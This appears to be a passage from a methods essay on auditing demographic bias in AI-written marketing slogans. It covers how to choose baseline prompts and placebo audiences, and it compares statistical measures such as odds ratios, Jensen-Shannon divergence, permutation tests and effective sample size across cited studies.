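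| Race | GPT-4o, universities | GPT-4o, neighbourhoods | Gemini 1.5 Pro, neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 77.6 → 79.7 | 39.2 → 39.2 | 39.0 → 41.1 |
| Black | 9.4 → 27.6 | 12.5 → 34.1 | 11.3 → 44.6 |
| Hispanic | 13.0 → 35.1 | 35.2 → 47.1 | 33.5 → 53.4 |
| Asian | 3.9 → 7.9 | 10.6 → 15.2 | 13.9 → 29.9 |

In all seven models, stating that the user was White changed the White share by less than 5 points, while stating that the user was Black raised the Black share by 11 to 43 points. These ranges exclude the neighbourhood figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which repeat its university figures. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that White users get much the same answer whether or not they mention their race, while other users have to reveal more to get an answer that reflects who they are.

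The results could also arise because the model makes no use of the word "White", in which case the small change for White users would be weak evidence of whom the general answer suits. A Black user also may not want a neighbourhood with more Black residents. Researchers could show people of each race the lists generated without a stated race and ask how well the recommendations suit them.

The study varied the user rather than the audience and measured places rather than wording, so its effect sizes don't apply to slogans, but the baseline problem does. If an auditor scored GPT-4o's neighbourhoods by how far each group's share moved, White users would score 0 and Black users about 22. The auditor couldn't tell from those scores whether the model treats users as White by default or just doesn't respond when they say they are White.

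### Distance from replies with no demographics

Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, used a measure that an auditor could apply directly to slogans. They had five models write what a character called Blake would say to another called Alex in 100 social situations. The baseline prompts gave no demographics. The other prompts gave both characters an identity of the same type, such as age, with an old Blake and a young Alex. They converted each reply into an embedding and measured how far it was from the baseline reply, using the same distance measure as the news study by Haque and colleagues.

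This table shows which identities for Blake produced the closest and farthest replies on average, with the number of models out of five in brackets:

| Characteristic | Closest to the baseline | Farthest from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Middle-aged (4) | Old (4) |
| Disability | Able-bodied (5) | Mentally disabled (5) |
| Gender | Male (2), female (2) | Non-binary (4) |
| Nationality | Native-born (4) | Immigrant (3) |
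| Appearance | Average-looking (3) | Mixed |
| Politics | Centrist (3) | Conservative (4) |
| Race | Caucasian (3) | Mixed |
| Religion | Atheist (4) | Buddhist (4) |

Tan and Lee's summary describes a default persona who is middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, Caucasian, atheist, centrist and male. The table doesn't support "male", because male and female Blakes tie. Tan and Lee also varied one characteristic at a time, so they didn't test whether any model defaults to a person with all seven.

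Some of these results would be likely even without a default. "Middle-aged", "centrist" and "average-looking" lie between two extremes. If a model's baseline reply were a blend of its replies for old, middle-aged and young people, the middle-aged reply would probably be closest to the baseline. "Able-bodied" also gives a model little guidance on what to write, because most writing about able-bodied people doesn't mention that they are able-bodied.

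The distance also measures how much a reply changed but not in what way. Two of the replies farthest from the baseline, at 0.62 and 0.59, came from an old Blake who called a young Alex "honey" and "kid". A reader has to look at the words to see that the replies became patronising.

Advertising copy speaks to its audience, not as its audience, which puts the audience in Alex's position. Changing Alex's identity affected the replies less than changing Blake's, so slogans may change less than these results suggest. The models were small, and each wrote only one reply per prompt at temperature zero, so the results don't show how much replies vary by chance. An auditor could reuse the method on slogans but shouldn't assume that the same groups would come out closest.

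### Whose judgments a model matches

A more direct way to find a model's default is to compare its answers with those of real people. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) does this for 23 open-weight models. The models rated how polite, intimate or offensive a text was on a five-point scale, and the paper compares their probabilities for the five answers with the ratings that people from different groups gave the same texts.

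When the prompt contained no demographic information, the models generally matched White and college-educated people best. They matched men and women about equally well, with average gaps below 0.01 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Among instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, the average gap between White and Black people was 0.047. That gap is equivalent to moving about 19% of the model's probability one step along the five-point scale.

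Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, found a similar pattern for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a five-point scale, both models' ratings were 0.14 to 0.22 points further from Black people's ratings than from White people's. They found no significant difference by gender and no single clear default persona. The two studies used the same collection of human ratings for politeness and offensiveness, so they are not fully independent.

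Occhipinti and colleagues also measured what happened when they told the models to answer as a member of a group. This table shows the politeness results for the instruction-tuned models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group | How the group's own ratings differed from the overall average | How naming the group changed the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |
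| Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.001 | +0.009 |

Naming White people changed the ratings most, although the models already matched White people best. So the group whose label changes a model's output least isn't necessarily the group the output fits best. This weakens any attempt, including Tan and Lee's, to infer a default audience from distances alone.

Newer models may also handle a missing identity differently. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models to guess a user's race from a request for advice. When the request contained no cue, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B nearly always guessed White, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown". That is encouraging, but GPT-5.2's guesses don't prove that its advice suits everyone equally. OLMo 2's advice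 changed more with dialect than the other two models' did, even though it never guessed from African American dialect that a user was Black.

None of these studies tested marketing copy, where the default audience probably depends on the product. In the eBay study, models given listings with no stated gender sometimes linked dolls to girls and tools to men. When no audience is named, a model might write a savings account slogan for readers with a salary and a power drill slogan for men.

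An auditor could train a classifier to distinguish a model's slogans for women from its slogans for men, with the gendered words masked, and then run it on slogans the model wrote for no named audience. If the classifier labelled 80% of these as men's slogans, the baseline would be closer to how the model writes for men than to how it writes for women. This test would not measure whether men prefer those slogans.

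### The wording of the baseline

The bank could leave the audience out of its request or ask for a slogan aimed at "everyone", "a person" or "any individual", and each version could produce different copy. "Everyone" might encourage a line about banking for all. The savings-slogan study used "any individual", which might encourage a line about independence. In that case, the general slogans would contain more empowerment terms than if the prompt had omitted the phrase, and the women's slogans would look closer to the baseline.

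In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT-3.5 to take on various identities while answering questions from 24 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used three baselines: no persona, "Human" and "Average Human". Scores with no persona and with "Human" weren't significantly different, but "Average Human" scored lower. Most of the demographic personas did significantly worse than "Human", and only some did worse than "Average Human". The number of groups that seemed to be at a disadvantage therefore depended on whether the baseline included the word "average".

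The wording of the instruction that assigned the persona also affected accuracy. Gupta and colleagues averaged their results over three versions, including "You are" and "Take the role of". The average drop in accuracy for a physically disabled persona was 40% across all three versions, but 53% with one version alone.

Schäfer and colleagues found that a prompt with no persona and one describing "a person of any gender, any race, any age" gave similar results. But their task was to choose a rating from five fixed labels, and a slogan leaves much more room for a phrase like "any gender" to affect the wording.

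The wording used to name a group can matter even more. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compared nine kinds of English prompt, combining three ways of assigning a role with three ways of indicating who the person is. When the prompt asked Gemma 3 27B to think of someone explicitly labelled Hispanic, 69.5% of its self-descriptions were in a language other than English, but none were when the same information appeared as answers in an interview.

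The study counted stereotyped words using White people and men as the reference groups, so a prompt scores better when its descriptions of other groups read more like those of White people and men. Names and interviews may reduce stereotyping, but a low count could also mean that the model's output no longer reflects the identity and has gone back to the default.

Researchers haven't settled on one neutral wording. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) asks models to answer as a human respondent without naming a country. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) tells them to use their "default judgment without adopting a culture or persona". The second wording asks for the model's default, so it is much better suited to studying that default than to avoiding it.

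An auditor of marketing copy can generate baselines from several wordings and publish the result for each. If slogans written for women contain more empowerment terms than every baseline, the finding doesn't depend on the choice of wording. If the difference disappears when "any individual" replaces "everyone", it depends on the baseline's wording as much as on naming women.

### The effect of naming any audience

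Even if the baseline had no default audience, the difference between it and the slogans for women would include both the effect of naming any audience and the effect of naming women in particular. The politeness ratings show what such a shared effect can look like. Naming any of the five groups raised the models' ratings, by about 0.022 on average, even though the groups' own ratings weren't all above the overall average. But naming a group doesn't always move ratings in the same direction. For offensiveness, naming Black people raised the ratings by 0.080, while naming White people lowered them by 0.026.

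Tonneau and colleagues found a similar pattern in 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. They measured how far adding a cue to the user's race shifted each answer from the baseline. These shifts correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users when the type of cue was the same, such as a name, but at about 0.66 between users of the same race when the type of cue differed. They concluded that the type of cue mattered more than the race it indicated.

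Part of the first correlation could come from the baseline itself, because both groups' movements are measured from the same answers. If a baseline answer happens to be unusually low, both groups will appear to have moved up. Suppose that cues have no effect and answers vary only by chance. With n answers for each group and n₀ baseline answers to the same request, the correlation would be

r = n / (n + n₀)

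Tonneau and colleagues used 100 names for each race and source of names, giving 100 answers per race for every baseline answer. With that ratio, random errors in the shared baseline could by themselves produce a correlation of 100/101, or 0.99, which is also the correlation they report for names. This doesn't prove that chance produced the result, because a real effect of adding any name would look the same. An auditor could separate the two explanations by generating two sets of general slogans and comparing the women's slogans with one set and the men's with the other. The two comparisons would then not share random baseline errors, so any remaining agreement would point to a real common effect.

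Correlation also doesn't measure how large a change is. If a cue raised recommended salaries by $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000 for White users and by twice as much for Black users, the correlation between the two sets of increases would still be 1.

### Placebo audiences and other reference points

An auditor can separate the effect of targeting from the effect of the demographic group by adding a placebo audience, which is a named audience with no demographic content, such as "people who bank online". The prompt still asks for targeted copy but leaves out the demographic group, just as a placebo pill in a drug trial leaves out the active ingredient.

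Schäfer and colleagues tested placebo descriptions of people, using their height, star sign, house number, favourite colour and something they enjoy. Some of these changed the models' ratings by more than demographic descriptions did. The placebo changes didn't follow a pattern from one height or star sign to another, but some of the demographic changes did. For instance, Claude's politeness ratings moved by 0.16 points for people aged 18 to 24, rising to 0.26 for people over 65.

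These averages count the size of each change but not its direction, so random variation adds to them instead of canceling out. The team ran each experiment only once, so there is no estimate of how large that variation is. A demographic shift of 0.19 is weak evidence of bias if naming a star sign or repeating the run produces a shift of the same size.

A placebo audience needs to be chosen more carefully for marketing copy than for ratings. A slogan for "people who live at number 45" might contain a joke about the number, which no slogan for women would. "People who bank online" sounds more natural, but it could lead the model to mention apps and write for a younger customer. No single phrase is likely to be both natural and free of associations, so it is safer to use several, such as "people who bank online", "people who visit a branch" and "people who already have an account". The spread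 between the resulting slogans shows how much copy varies with an arbitrary audience. If the slogans for women fall within that spread, there is little evidence that gender made the difference.

The average over all the groups can serve as another reference point. It doesn't require a neutral prompt, and every condition in it names an audience. But the differences from the average add up to zero, so it can't show a change that affects every group. It also depends on which groups the auditor includes. The savings-slogan study had four levels of education but three categories for each of its other characteristics, so education would count for a quarter of an overall average. Comparing women with the average of the three gender groups would avoid this, although the auditor would still have to decide whether to weight non-binary people as a third of that average or by their share of the population.

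Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers and found that measures of bias use different reference points, which they call backgrounds. A background can be all the examples in a test, the examples for a privileged group, or the original text before anyone changed the group it mentions. They argue that the choice should depend on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher can compare a group with all the examples to see whether its results differ from the model's general performance, or with a privileged group to see whether it is treated worse.

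In the following invented case, a model's slogans contain 80 empowerment terms per 100 slogans for women and 50 for men:

| Reference point | Terms per 100 slogans | Women's difference | Men's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audience phrase | 30 | +50 | +20 |
| "For everyone" | 35 | +45 | +15 |
| Average of several placebo audiences | 50 | +30 | 0 |
| Average of women and men | 65 | +15 | −15 |

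The first row shows what an advertiser would change by adding a group to an otherwise identical request. The second shows that a small part of that change depends on how the auditor words the baseline. With the placebo audiences as the reference, the difference for men disappears, which suggests that their 20 extra terms came from naming an audience at all rather than from naming men. Copy for women still has 30 more terms than the placebo copy. The last row compares the two groups only with each other, so it doesn't show that both get more empowerment language than the general slogans contain.

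If the auditor had used only the first row, they might have reported that the model adds empowerment language for both genders. That would be accurate, but it would leave out that the model also adds it for people who bank online.

### What a baseline that isn't neutral can still show

The gap between women and men is 30 terms in every row of the table because subtracting the same number from both groups doesn't change the difference between them. A baseline that leans toward men can therefore still be useful for comparing the two groups.

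The direction of a change is also useful even if the baseline is not neutral. If naming women as the audience halves the mentions of the interest rate, the bank can start restoring them without determining whether the general slogans were in effect written for men.

This defence works for a count with a plus or minus sign, but not for a distance. If the men's slogans are at 0.3 on some scale, the women's at 0.7 and the general slogans at 0.5, a measure that ignores direction would give both groups the same score of 0.2, despite the gap of 0.4 between them. If the general slogans were at 0.3 instead, men would score 0 and women 0.4, although neither group's copy had changed. Tan and Lee's embedding distance has this problem, and so does the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic that Yilmaz and Ashqar use to compare each group with "any individual". With measures like these, a default audience can change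 which group appears to get the most unusual copy.

The baseline also has to stay the same for comparisons over time to be valid. Suppose a model's slogans for women contain 60 empowerment terms per 100 slogans and its general slogans contain 30. After an update, the slogans for women still contain 60, but the general ones now contain 50. The difference has fallen from 30 to 10, so a developer could report that the model had become less biased toward women, even though only the general slogans changed. Publishing the average for every condition, including the baseline, would let readers see this.

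## Which number measures the difference

Two auditors who count the same words in the same slogans can still report very different results, because there are several ways to turn the counts into a number. Take a model that writes 100 slogans in each of three conditions. An empowerment word appears in 10 of the general slogans, 30 of the slogans for women and 15 of the slogans for men. Four common measures compare each group with the baseline:

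| Measure | Women | Men | Value for a group that matches the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 20 points | 5 points | 0 |
| Ratio | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Odds ratio | 3.86 | 1.59 | 1 |
| Share of the total | 54.5% | 27.3% | 18.2%, the baseline's own share |

All of these figures are correct, but "20 points more" and "over half of all the empowerment language" leave readers with different impressions.

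### Differences, ratios and shares

The difference is the easiest to interpret. For every 100 slogans, naming women adds 20 that contain an empowerment word. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one batch of slogans to the next, is

SE = √[p_g(1 − p_g)/n + p_b(1 − p_b)/n]

where p_g and p_b are the proportions for the group and the baseline, and n is the number of slogans in each condition. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference:

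| Comparison | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Women − baseline | 20 points | 9 to 31 |
| Men − baseline | 5 points | −4 to 14 |
| Women − men | 15 points | 4 to 26 |

The interval for men includes both zero and 14, so these slogans don't show whether naming men has an effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing intervals like these whenever researchers compare two models' test scores, and the same advice applies to comparing two sets of slogans.

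Ratios are useful for rare features, where a small difference in points can be a large relative change. But they depend heavily on the baseline. If only 2 general slogans contained an empowerment word, the ratios would rise to 15 for women and 7.5 for men, although the gap between women and men would still be 15 points. One more such general slogan would lower the women's ratio from 15 to 10. The 95% interval for the ratio of 15 runs from about 4 to 61.

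The word appears three times as often in slogans for women as in general ones, but the odds ratio is (30/70) / (10/90), or 3.86, which readers often take to mean "nearly four times as often". The mismatch is larger for common words. If a word appeared in 80 of 100 slogans for women and 60 of 100 general ones, it would be 1.33 times as frequent in the slogans for women, but the odds ratio would be 2.67.

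One advantage of the odds ratio is that it shows the same size of difference whether the auditor counts slogans with the word or without it. Counting those without it changes the odds ratio from 3.86 to 1/3.86, which is the same difference in the other direction. The plain ratio changes from 3.0 to 70/90, or 0.78, which looks like a much smaller difference.

Shares of the total are the hardest to defend because they change whenever the auditor adds a group. If the model also wrote 100 slogans for non-binary people and 45 of them contained an empowerment word, women's share would fall from 54.5% to 30% and men's from 27.3% to 15%, even though the slogans for women and men would be the same. The savings-slogan study's relative bias score also divides by a total over all the groups.

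All of these measures need to show whether a group is above or below the baseline. If one group gets 5 empowering slogans and another gets 15, both differ from a baseline of 10 by 5 slogans, but they differ from each other by 10.

### Rare words

If no general slogan contained the word, the ratio and the odds ratio would both involve division by zero. Researchers usually avoid this by smoothing, which adds a small constant to each count. Islam added 1, and others add 0.5. The choice hardly matters when the baseline count is 10, since the women's odds ratio is 3.73 with 0.5 and 3.61 with 1. But when the baseline count is 0, the odds ratio is 87 with 0.5 and 44 with 1. It then mostly reflects the constant, so it is better to publish the raw counts.

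This becomes a bigger problem when a program compares every word in the slogans, because most words are rare and the rarest tend to have the most extreme ratios. One solution is to calculate log-odds with a prior, as the Marked Words method does. The program adds some imaginary words to each set, in the proportions found in all the slogans combined, so that a word needs real evidence to stand out. For each word it calculates

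δ = ln[(y_g + α) / (n_g + A − y_g − α)] − ln[(y_b + α) / (n_b + A − y_b − α)]

z ≈ δ / √[1/(y_g + α) + 1/(y_b + α)]

where y is the word's count in the group's slogans (g) or the baseline (b), n is the total number of words in that set, A is the number of imaginary words added to each set, and α is how many of those are the word in question.

Suppose the empowerment word in the example is "confidence", every slogan is eight words long, and no slogan uses the word twice. Each set then has 800 words. Suppose also that "fearless" appears three times in the slogans for women and never in the general ones. With 800 imaginary words added to each set, the results are:

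| Word | Count for women | Baseline count | Odds ratio after adding 0.5 | Odds ratio with the prior | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 30 | 10 | 2.98 | 1.69 | 2.27 |
| Fearless | 3 | 0 | 7.03 | 3.01 | 1.17 |

"Fearless" looks more gendered than "confidence" by odds ratio, but only "confidence" passes the usual z threshold of 1.96. Because z also rises with the amount of text, it shows how reliably a word differs rather than how much.

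Xu and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy example in which "rice" appears 14 times in recommendations for Asian women and never in those for White men. They report a z-score of 2.28, but they calculate it using a total of 25 words for Asian women, while the counts they list add up to 28. With the correct total, their formulas for the log-odds and its variance give about 2.03. A difference of 14 uses to none barely passes the threshold because the text for White men is only 12 words long.

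### Measures of whole texts

A word list can miss differences that nobody thought to look for. Measures of whole texts compare everything the model wrote, but they are harder to interpret.

#### Jensen-Shannon divergence

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often each word appears in two sets of text. If P and Q are the two sets of word frequencies and M is their average, then

JSD = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q), where H(P) = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

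H is the entropy, which is higher when a text spreads its words more evenly over a larger vocabulary. *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (2020) explains that the divergence is 0 when the word frequencies are identical and 1 when the texts have no words in common. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) explains the divergence more intuitively. Someone tosses a coin to pick one of the two sets, then reads out a random word from it. The divergence is how much information, in bits, the word gives a listener about which set it came from.

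The divergence is a sum over words, so an auditor can see how much each word adds. In the example, "confidence" makes up 3.75% of the words in the women's slogans and 1.25% of those in the general slogans, which adds about 0.0047 bits. For men, it adds about 0.00045 bits. The women's figure is about ten times the men's, but the gap from the general slogans in percentage points is only four times as large. Reading the divergence as a difference in percentage points would therefore exaggerate the contrast between women and men.

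A more serious problem is that small samples push the divergence up. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, show that two samples from the same source have a divergence above zero on average, because each sample happens to include some words that the other lacks. The size of this error follows from a standard result quoted in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026). With n words from a vocabulary of r, the estimated entropy is too low by about (r − 1)/2n, in units called nats. M combines both samples, so its error is half as large, and the two errors don't cancel:

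upward bias of the JSD ≈ (r − 1)/4n nats

For 800 words per set and a vocabulary of 200, two batches of slogans from the same prompt would have a divergence of roughly 0.062 nats, or 0.09 bits. This is 19 times what the word "confidence" adds to the divergence for women.

Generating more slogans reduces the bias less than the formula suggests, because new slogans bring new words. If the vocabulary grows with the square root of the text's length, halving the bias takes four times as much text. Gerlach and colleagues recommend a version of the divergence that gives more weight to common words and whose bias shrinks faster. It equals a quarter of the sum of the squared differences in word frequency.

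A larger baseline doesn't solve the problem either. Shade and Altmann (2023), in *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts*, derived the bias for texts of different lengths, and it doesn't disappear when only the longer text grows. Even so, they found that the divergence was fairly stable when lengths differed, unlike the Jaccard distance, which is the proportion of the texts' distinct words that appear in only one of them. If one text has twice the vocabulary of the other, at least half of those words appear in only one text, so the distance is at least 0.5 even if both texts came from the same prompt.

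#### Embedding distance and classifier accuracy

Shade and Altmann compared these measures on books, testing how well each one grouped texts by author, subject and period. Word-frequency divergence did well throughout, but embeddings did better on the shorter texts. That is a reason to use embeddings for slogans, which are much shorter than any book.

The average embedding distance between two sets of slogans is also above zero even when naming a group makes no difference, because responses to the same prompt vary. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how repetitive language models are, such responses typically had an average similarity above 0.8, even with settings meant to encourage variety. Suppose the average similarity is 0.82 among the women's slogans, 0.80 among the general ones and 0.78 between the two sets. The average distance between the sets is 1 − 0.78, or 0.22, but slogans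 within the same set already differ by an average of 0.19. Subtracting this ordinary variation leaves 0.03 as the part linked to naming women.

When the two sets are the same size, a classifier that guesses at random is right 50% of the time. One that labeled slogans with an empowerment word as "women" and the rest as "general" would correctly label 30 of the women's slogans and 90 of the general ones, or 60% overall. The same rule would be right 52.5% of the time for men's slogans. Real classifiers combine many words, so small differences can add up to high accuracy. Xu and colleagues' classifier distinguished recommendations by race with an average accuracy of 0.98, and by gender with 0.70 ± 0.21.

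High accuracy means that a difference is consistent, but the difference may still be small. Forcing a model to choose between two options can also make a small difference look large. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models about social groups with and without a forced choice. In one test of gender stereotypes, a 70-billion-parameter model had a preference of 0.82 on a scale from −1 to 1 when it had to choose between two options, but the size of its preference was only 0.09 when it considered each option separately. An auditor could likewise find a larger difference by asking an LLM judge which of two slogans is more empowering than by having it score each slogan separately.

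### When the model repeats the group's name

A model asked for slogans aimed at women will often put the word "women" in them. Yilmaz and Ashqar print one sample slogan for each of their 16 groups, and seven name the group outright, including "Savings made easy, man-style!" and one for "Brilliant Minds with PhDs". Measures computed on the whole text count these words like any others.

Suppose "women" appears once in half of the slogans for women and never in the general ones. These are its effects compared with those of "confidence":

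| Measure | "Confidence" in 30 slogans against 10 | "Women" in 50 slogans against 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the divergence | 0.005 bits | 0.031 bits |
| Accuracy of a classifier that uses only this word | 60% | 75% |

Adding "for women" to a slogan also moves its embedding, so the average distance rises even if the model changes nothing else. Word lists can have the same problem, because the personalization list in the savings-slogan study includes "high-income" and "retirees", and a slogan can score higher just by naming its group. A customer may care whether a slogan names her group, but that is a separate question from whether the model writes differently about her money.

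Auditors therefore often mask the names by deleting them or replacing them with a placeholder, which only partly solves the problem. Xu and colleagues removed references to gender and race before calculating the divergence, yet "genderneutral" and "inclusive" were still among the words that most distinguished recommendations for non-binary people from those for men. Deleting those words too would leave subtler references, such as the "solo savings journey" that ChatGPT offered single people.

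Masking can itself reveal the group. If a placeholder appears in half of the women's slogans and in none of the general ones, a classifier can use it as it would have used "women". Deleting the word instead can leave a slogan like "Empowering, one dollar at a time", which is also easy to spot. The problem is smaller when comparing women with men, because both sets contain placeholders, though perhaps not equally often.

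It is also unclear where to stop masking words. "Family" might be a hint about the intended reader or the kind of stereotype the auditor is looking for. It makes sense to calculate the score with and without masking, and to list the words that contribute most to each score.

### Testing against chance

Yilmaz and Ashqar chose the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative curves. In the example, 90% of the general slogans and 70% of the women's contain no empowerment word, so D is 0.20. With n slogans in one set and m in the other, the usual approximation for the p-value is

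p ≈ 2 exp[−2D² × nm/(n + m)]

which gives about 0.04. A two-proportion test, which compares the two percentages directly, gives

z = (0.30 − 0.10) / √(2 × 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) ≈ 3.54

where 0.20 is the proportion for both sets combined. The p-value is about 0.0004, roughly a hundredth of the other one.

The two results differ because the Kolmogorov-Smirnov formula assumes measurements that rarely tie, such as people's heights. Counts of words in slogans are mostly 0 or 1, and with so many ties the formula gives p-values that are too large. With 100 slogans in each set, a gap must be about 20 percentage points to be significant under this test, whereas about 10 is enough under the two-proportion test when the baseline is 10%. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is more useful for scores that vary smoothly, where two sets may have the same average but a different spread.

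Comparing 16 groups with the baseline on four themes takes 64 tests. At a threshold of 0.05, these would produce about three false alarms on average (0.05 × 64) even if no group really differed from the baseline. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 96%. Because all the groups share a baseline, the tests aren't independent and false alarms tend to cluster, but the average stays the same.

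The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/64, or about 0.0008. The women's result meets it with the two-proportion test but not with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, so whether the auditor reports a finding depends on the choice of test. The Holm correction is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/64, the next smallest with 0.05/63 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

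A stricter threshold requires more data. A formula in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) implies that an auditor needs about 2.2 times as many slogans for 64 tests as for one to have an 80% chance of detecting a given effect.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends choosing one or a few main comparisons in advance, correcting for multiple testing among those, and labelling everything else as exploratory. It also asks researchers to disclose the prompts they tried and abandoned. The same rules should apply to the choice of measure. An auditor who calculates a ratio, a divergence and a classifier's accuracy has run three tests, even if they publish only the significant result.

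### The noise floor

If the true rate of empowerment words in general slogans is 10%, two batches of 100 from the same prompt will differ by more than about 8 points one time in 20. The men's difference of 5 points is within that range, and the women's difference of 20 is far outside it.

A single repeat could be unusually close to the first batch or unusually far from it. A permutation test gives a better picture without generating more slogans:

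1. Calculate the measure for the women's slogans and the general slogans.
2. Mix all 200 together and divide them at random into two sets of 100.
3. Calculate the same measure for the two random sets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, and find how often the random result is at least as large as the real one.

This works for divergences, embedding distances and classifier accuracy, and it accounts for the upward bias because the random sets have the same bias. In the example, it also gives a p-value below 0.001 with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, so the ties caused the problem rather than the statistic.

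Rauba and colleagues used a permutation test to see whether assigning a model a role changed its answers to a healthcare question. The score for the change in GPT-4's answers was 0.22 when it acted as a doctor, which wasn't significant, and 0.32 when it acted as a comedian, which was. A score above zero therefore doesn't by itself show that the role changed the answers. The noise floor, which is the score that random variation alone produces, also differs between models. A score of 0.25 for GPT-4 as a medical practitioner wasn't significant, while 0.24 for Gemma 2 9B as a nurse was. Of the 72 combinations of role and model, 18 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about four.

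#### Near-duplicates

Models often repeat themselves. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes asking a model for exam questions five at a time. After 200 batches, 34% of the questions in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. Some models repeat themselves much more than others. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. Gemma 3 27B repeated particular phrases in 64% of its outputs, while 99.5% of GPT-5.1's ideas were unique.

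Duplicates don't by themselves make a count wrong. If a model writes the same slogan in 25 of 100 separate conversations, that is good evidence that the model will write it about a quarter of the time, and deleting the copies would hide this. But if that slogan accounts for 25 of the 30 women's slogans with an empowerment word, the finding is mostly about one slogan, and a small change to the prompt might remove it.

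Duplicates are a more direct problem for classifiers, which can score well by memorizing near-identical slogans that appear in both the training and test sets. Keeping each cluster of near-duplicates in a single set prevents this.

### One prompt or many

A hundred slogans from one prompt are weak evidence of how a model writes for women in general, because another marketer would word the request differently. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) similarly argues that, in psychology experiments on language models, treating repeated answers to one prompt as answers from different people makes the confidence intervals too narrow. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) traces the mistake to a problem the psychologist Herbert Clark described in 1973, in which researchers tested a few words and drew conclusions about language as a whole.

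Survey statisticians account for this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of outputs, m is the number per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. Small correlations matter when m is large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is only 29% of the actual one.

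Outputs from the same prompt can be highly correlated. Haase and colleagues collected 100 outputs from each model for each of ten prompts. The prompt accounted for 36.4% of the variance in originality, models reacting differently to prompts for 12.1%, repeated sampling for 10.6%, and differences between models for the rest. Within one model, the correlation between outputs from the same prompt is therefore (36.4 + 12.1) / (36.4 + 12.1 + 10.6), or about 0.82, which gives 100 outputs from one prompt an effective sample size of 1.2. For the number of ideas, the correlation is about 0.31 and the effective sample size is 3.2.

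Slogan audits should do better than this. Some of the ten prompts differed a lot, such as one that gave the model a creative persona, and an audit with paired prompts cancels out whatever a wording does to both conditions. What matters is how much the gap itself varies between wordings. Suppose the gap between the women's slogans and the baseline averages 20 points but varies with a standard deviation of 10 points from one wording to another. With 100 slogans per condition and k wordings,

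SE² ≈ 10²/k + 5.5²

where 5.5 is the standard error, in points, from the earlier calculation. These are the results for three ways of dividing up the slogans:

| Wordings | Slogans per wording | Standard error | 95% margin | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11.4 points | ±22 | 24 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.3 points | ±12 | 78 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.6 points | ±11 | 100 |

With only one prompt wording, the interval for women runs from −2 to 42 points instead of 9 to 31, so it includes zero. The auditor wouldn't notice, because slogans from a single prompt can't show how much results vary between wordings. Generating 10,000 slogans from that prompt would still leave a margin of error of about 20 points.

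Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, tested this trade-off on eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 200 stereotypes and hundreds of prompt templates. The models changed their answer at least once in 6.3% of cases when asked the same question three times, and in 10.5% when asked it in three different wordings. The team then simulated audits that used only 200 responses per model and compared their bias scores with those from the full set. Audits that used a single template were off by 10.63 percentage points on average, and audits that spread the responses at random over all the templates were off by 1.86.

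That contrast is larger than rewording alone would produce, because the templates also varied the task, the role and the tone. The models were answering questions about stereotypes rather than writing slogans. Still, spreading the responses across templates removed most of the error without requiring any more responses.

*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to gender or made it obvious that the task was a test. Adding new wordings may therefore not help if they all sound like a bias test, because they could share the same distortion. Requests copied from real marketing briefs would be safer.

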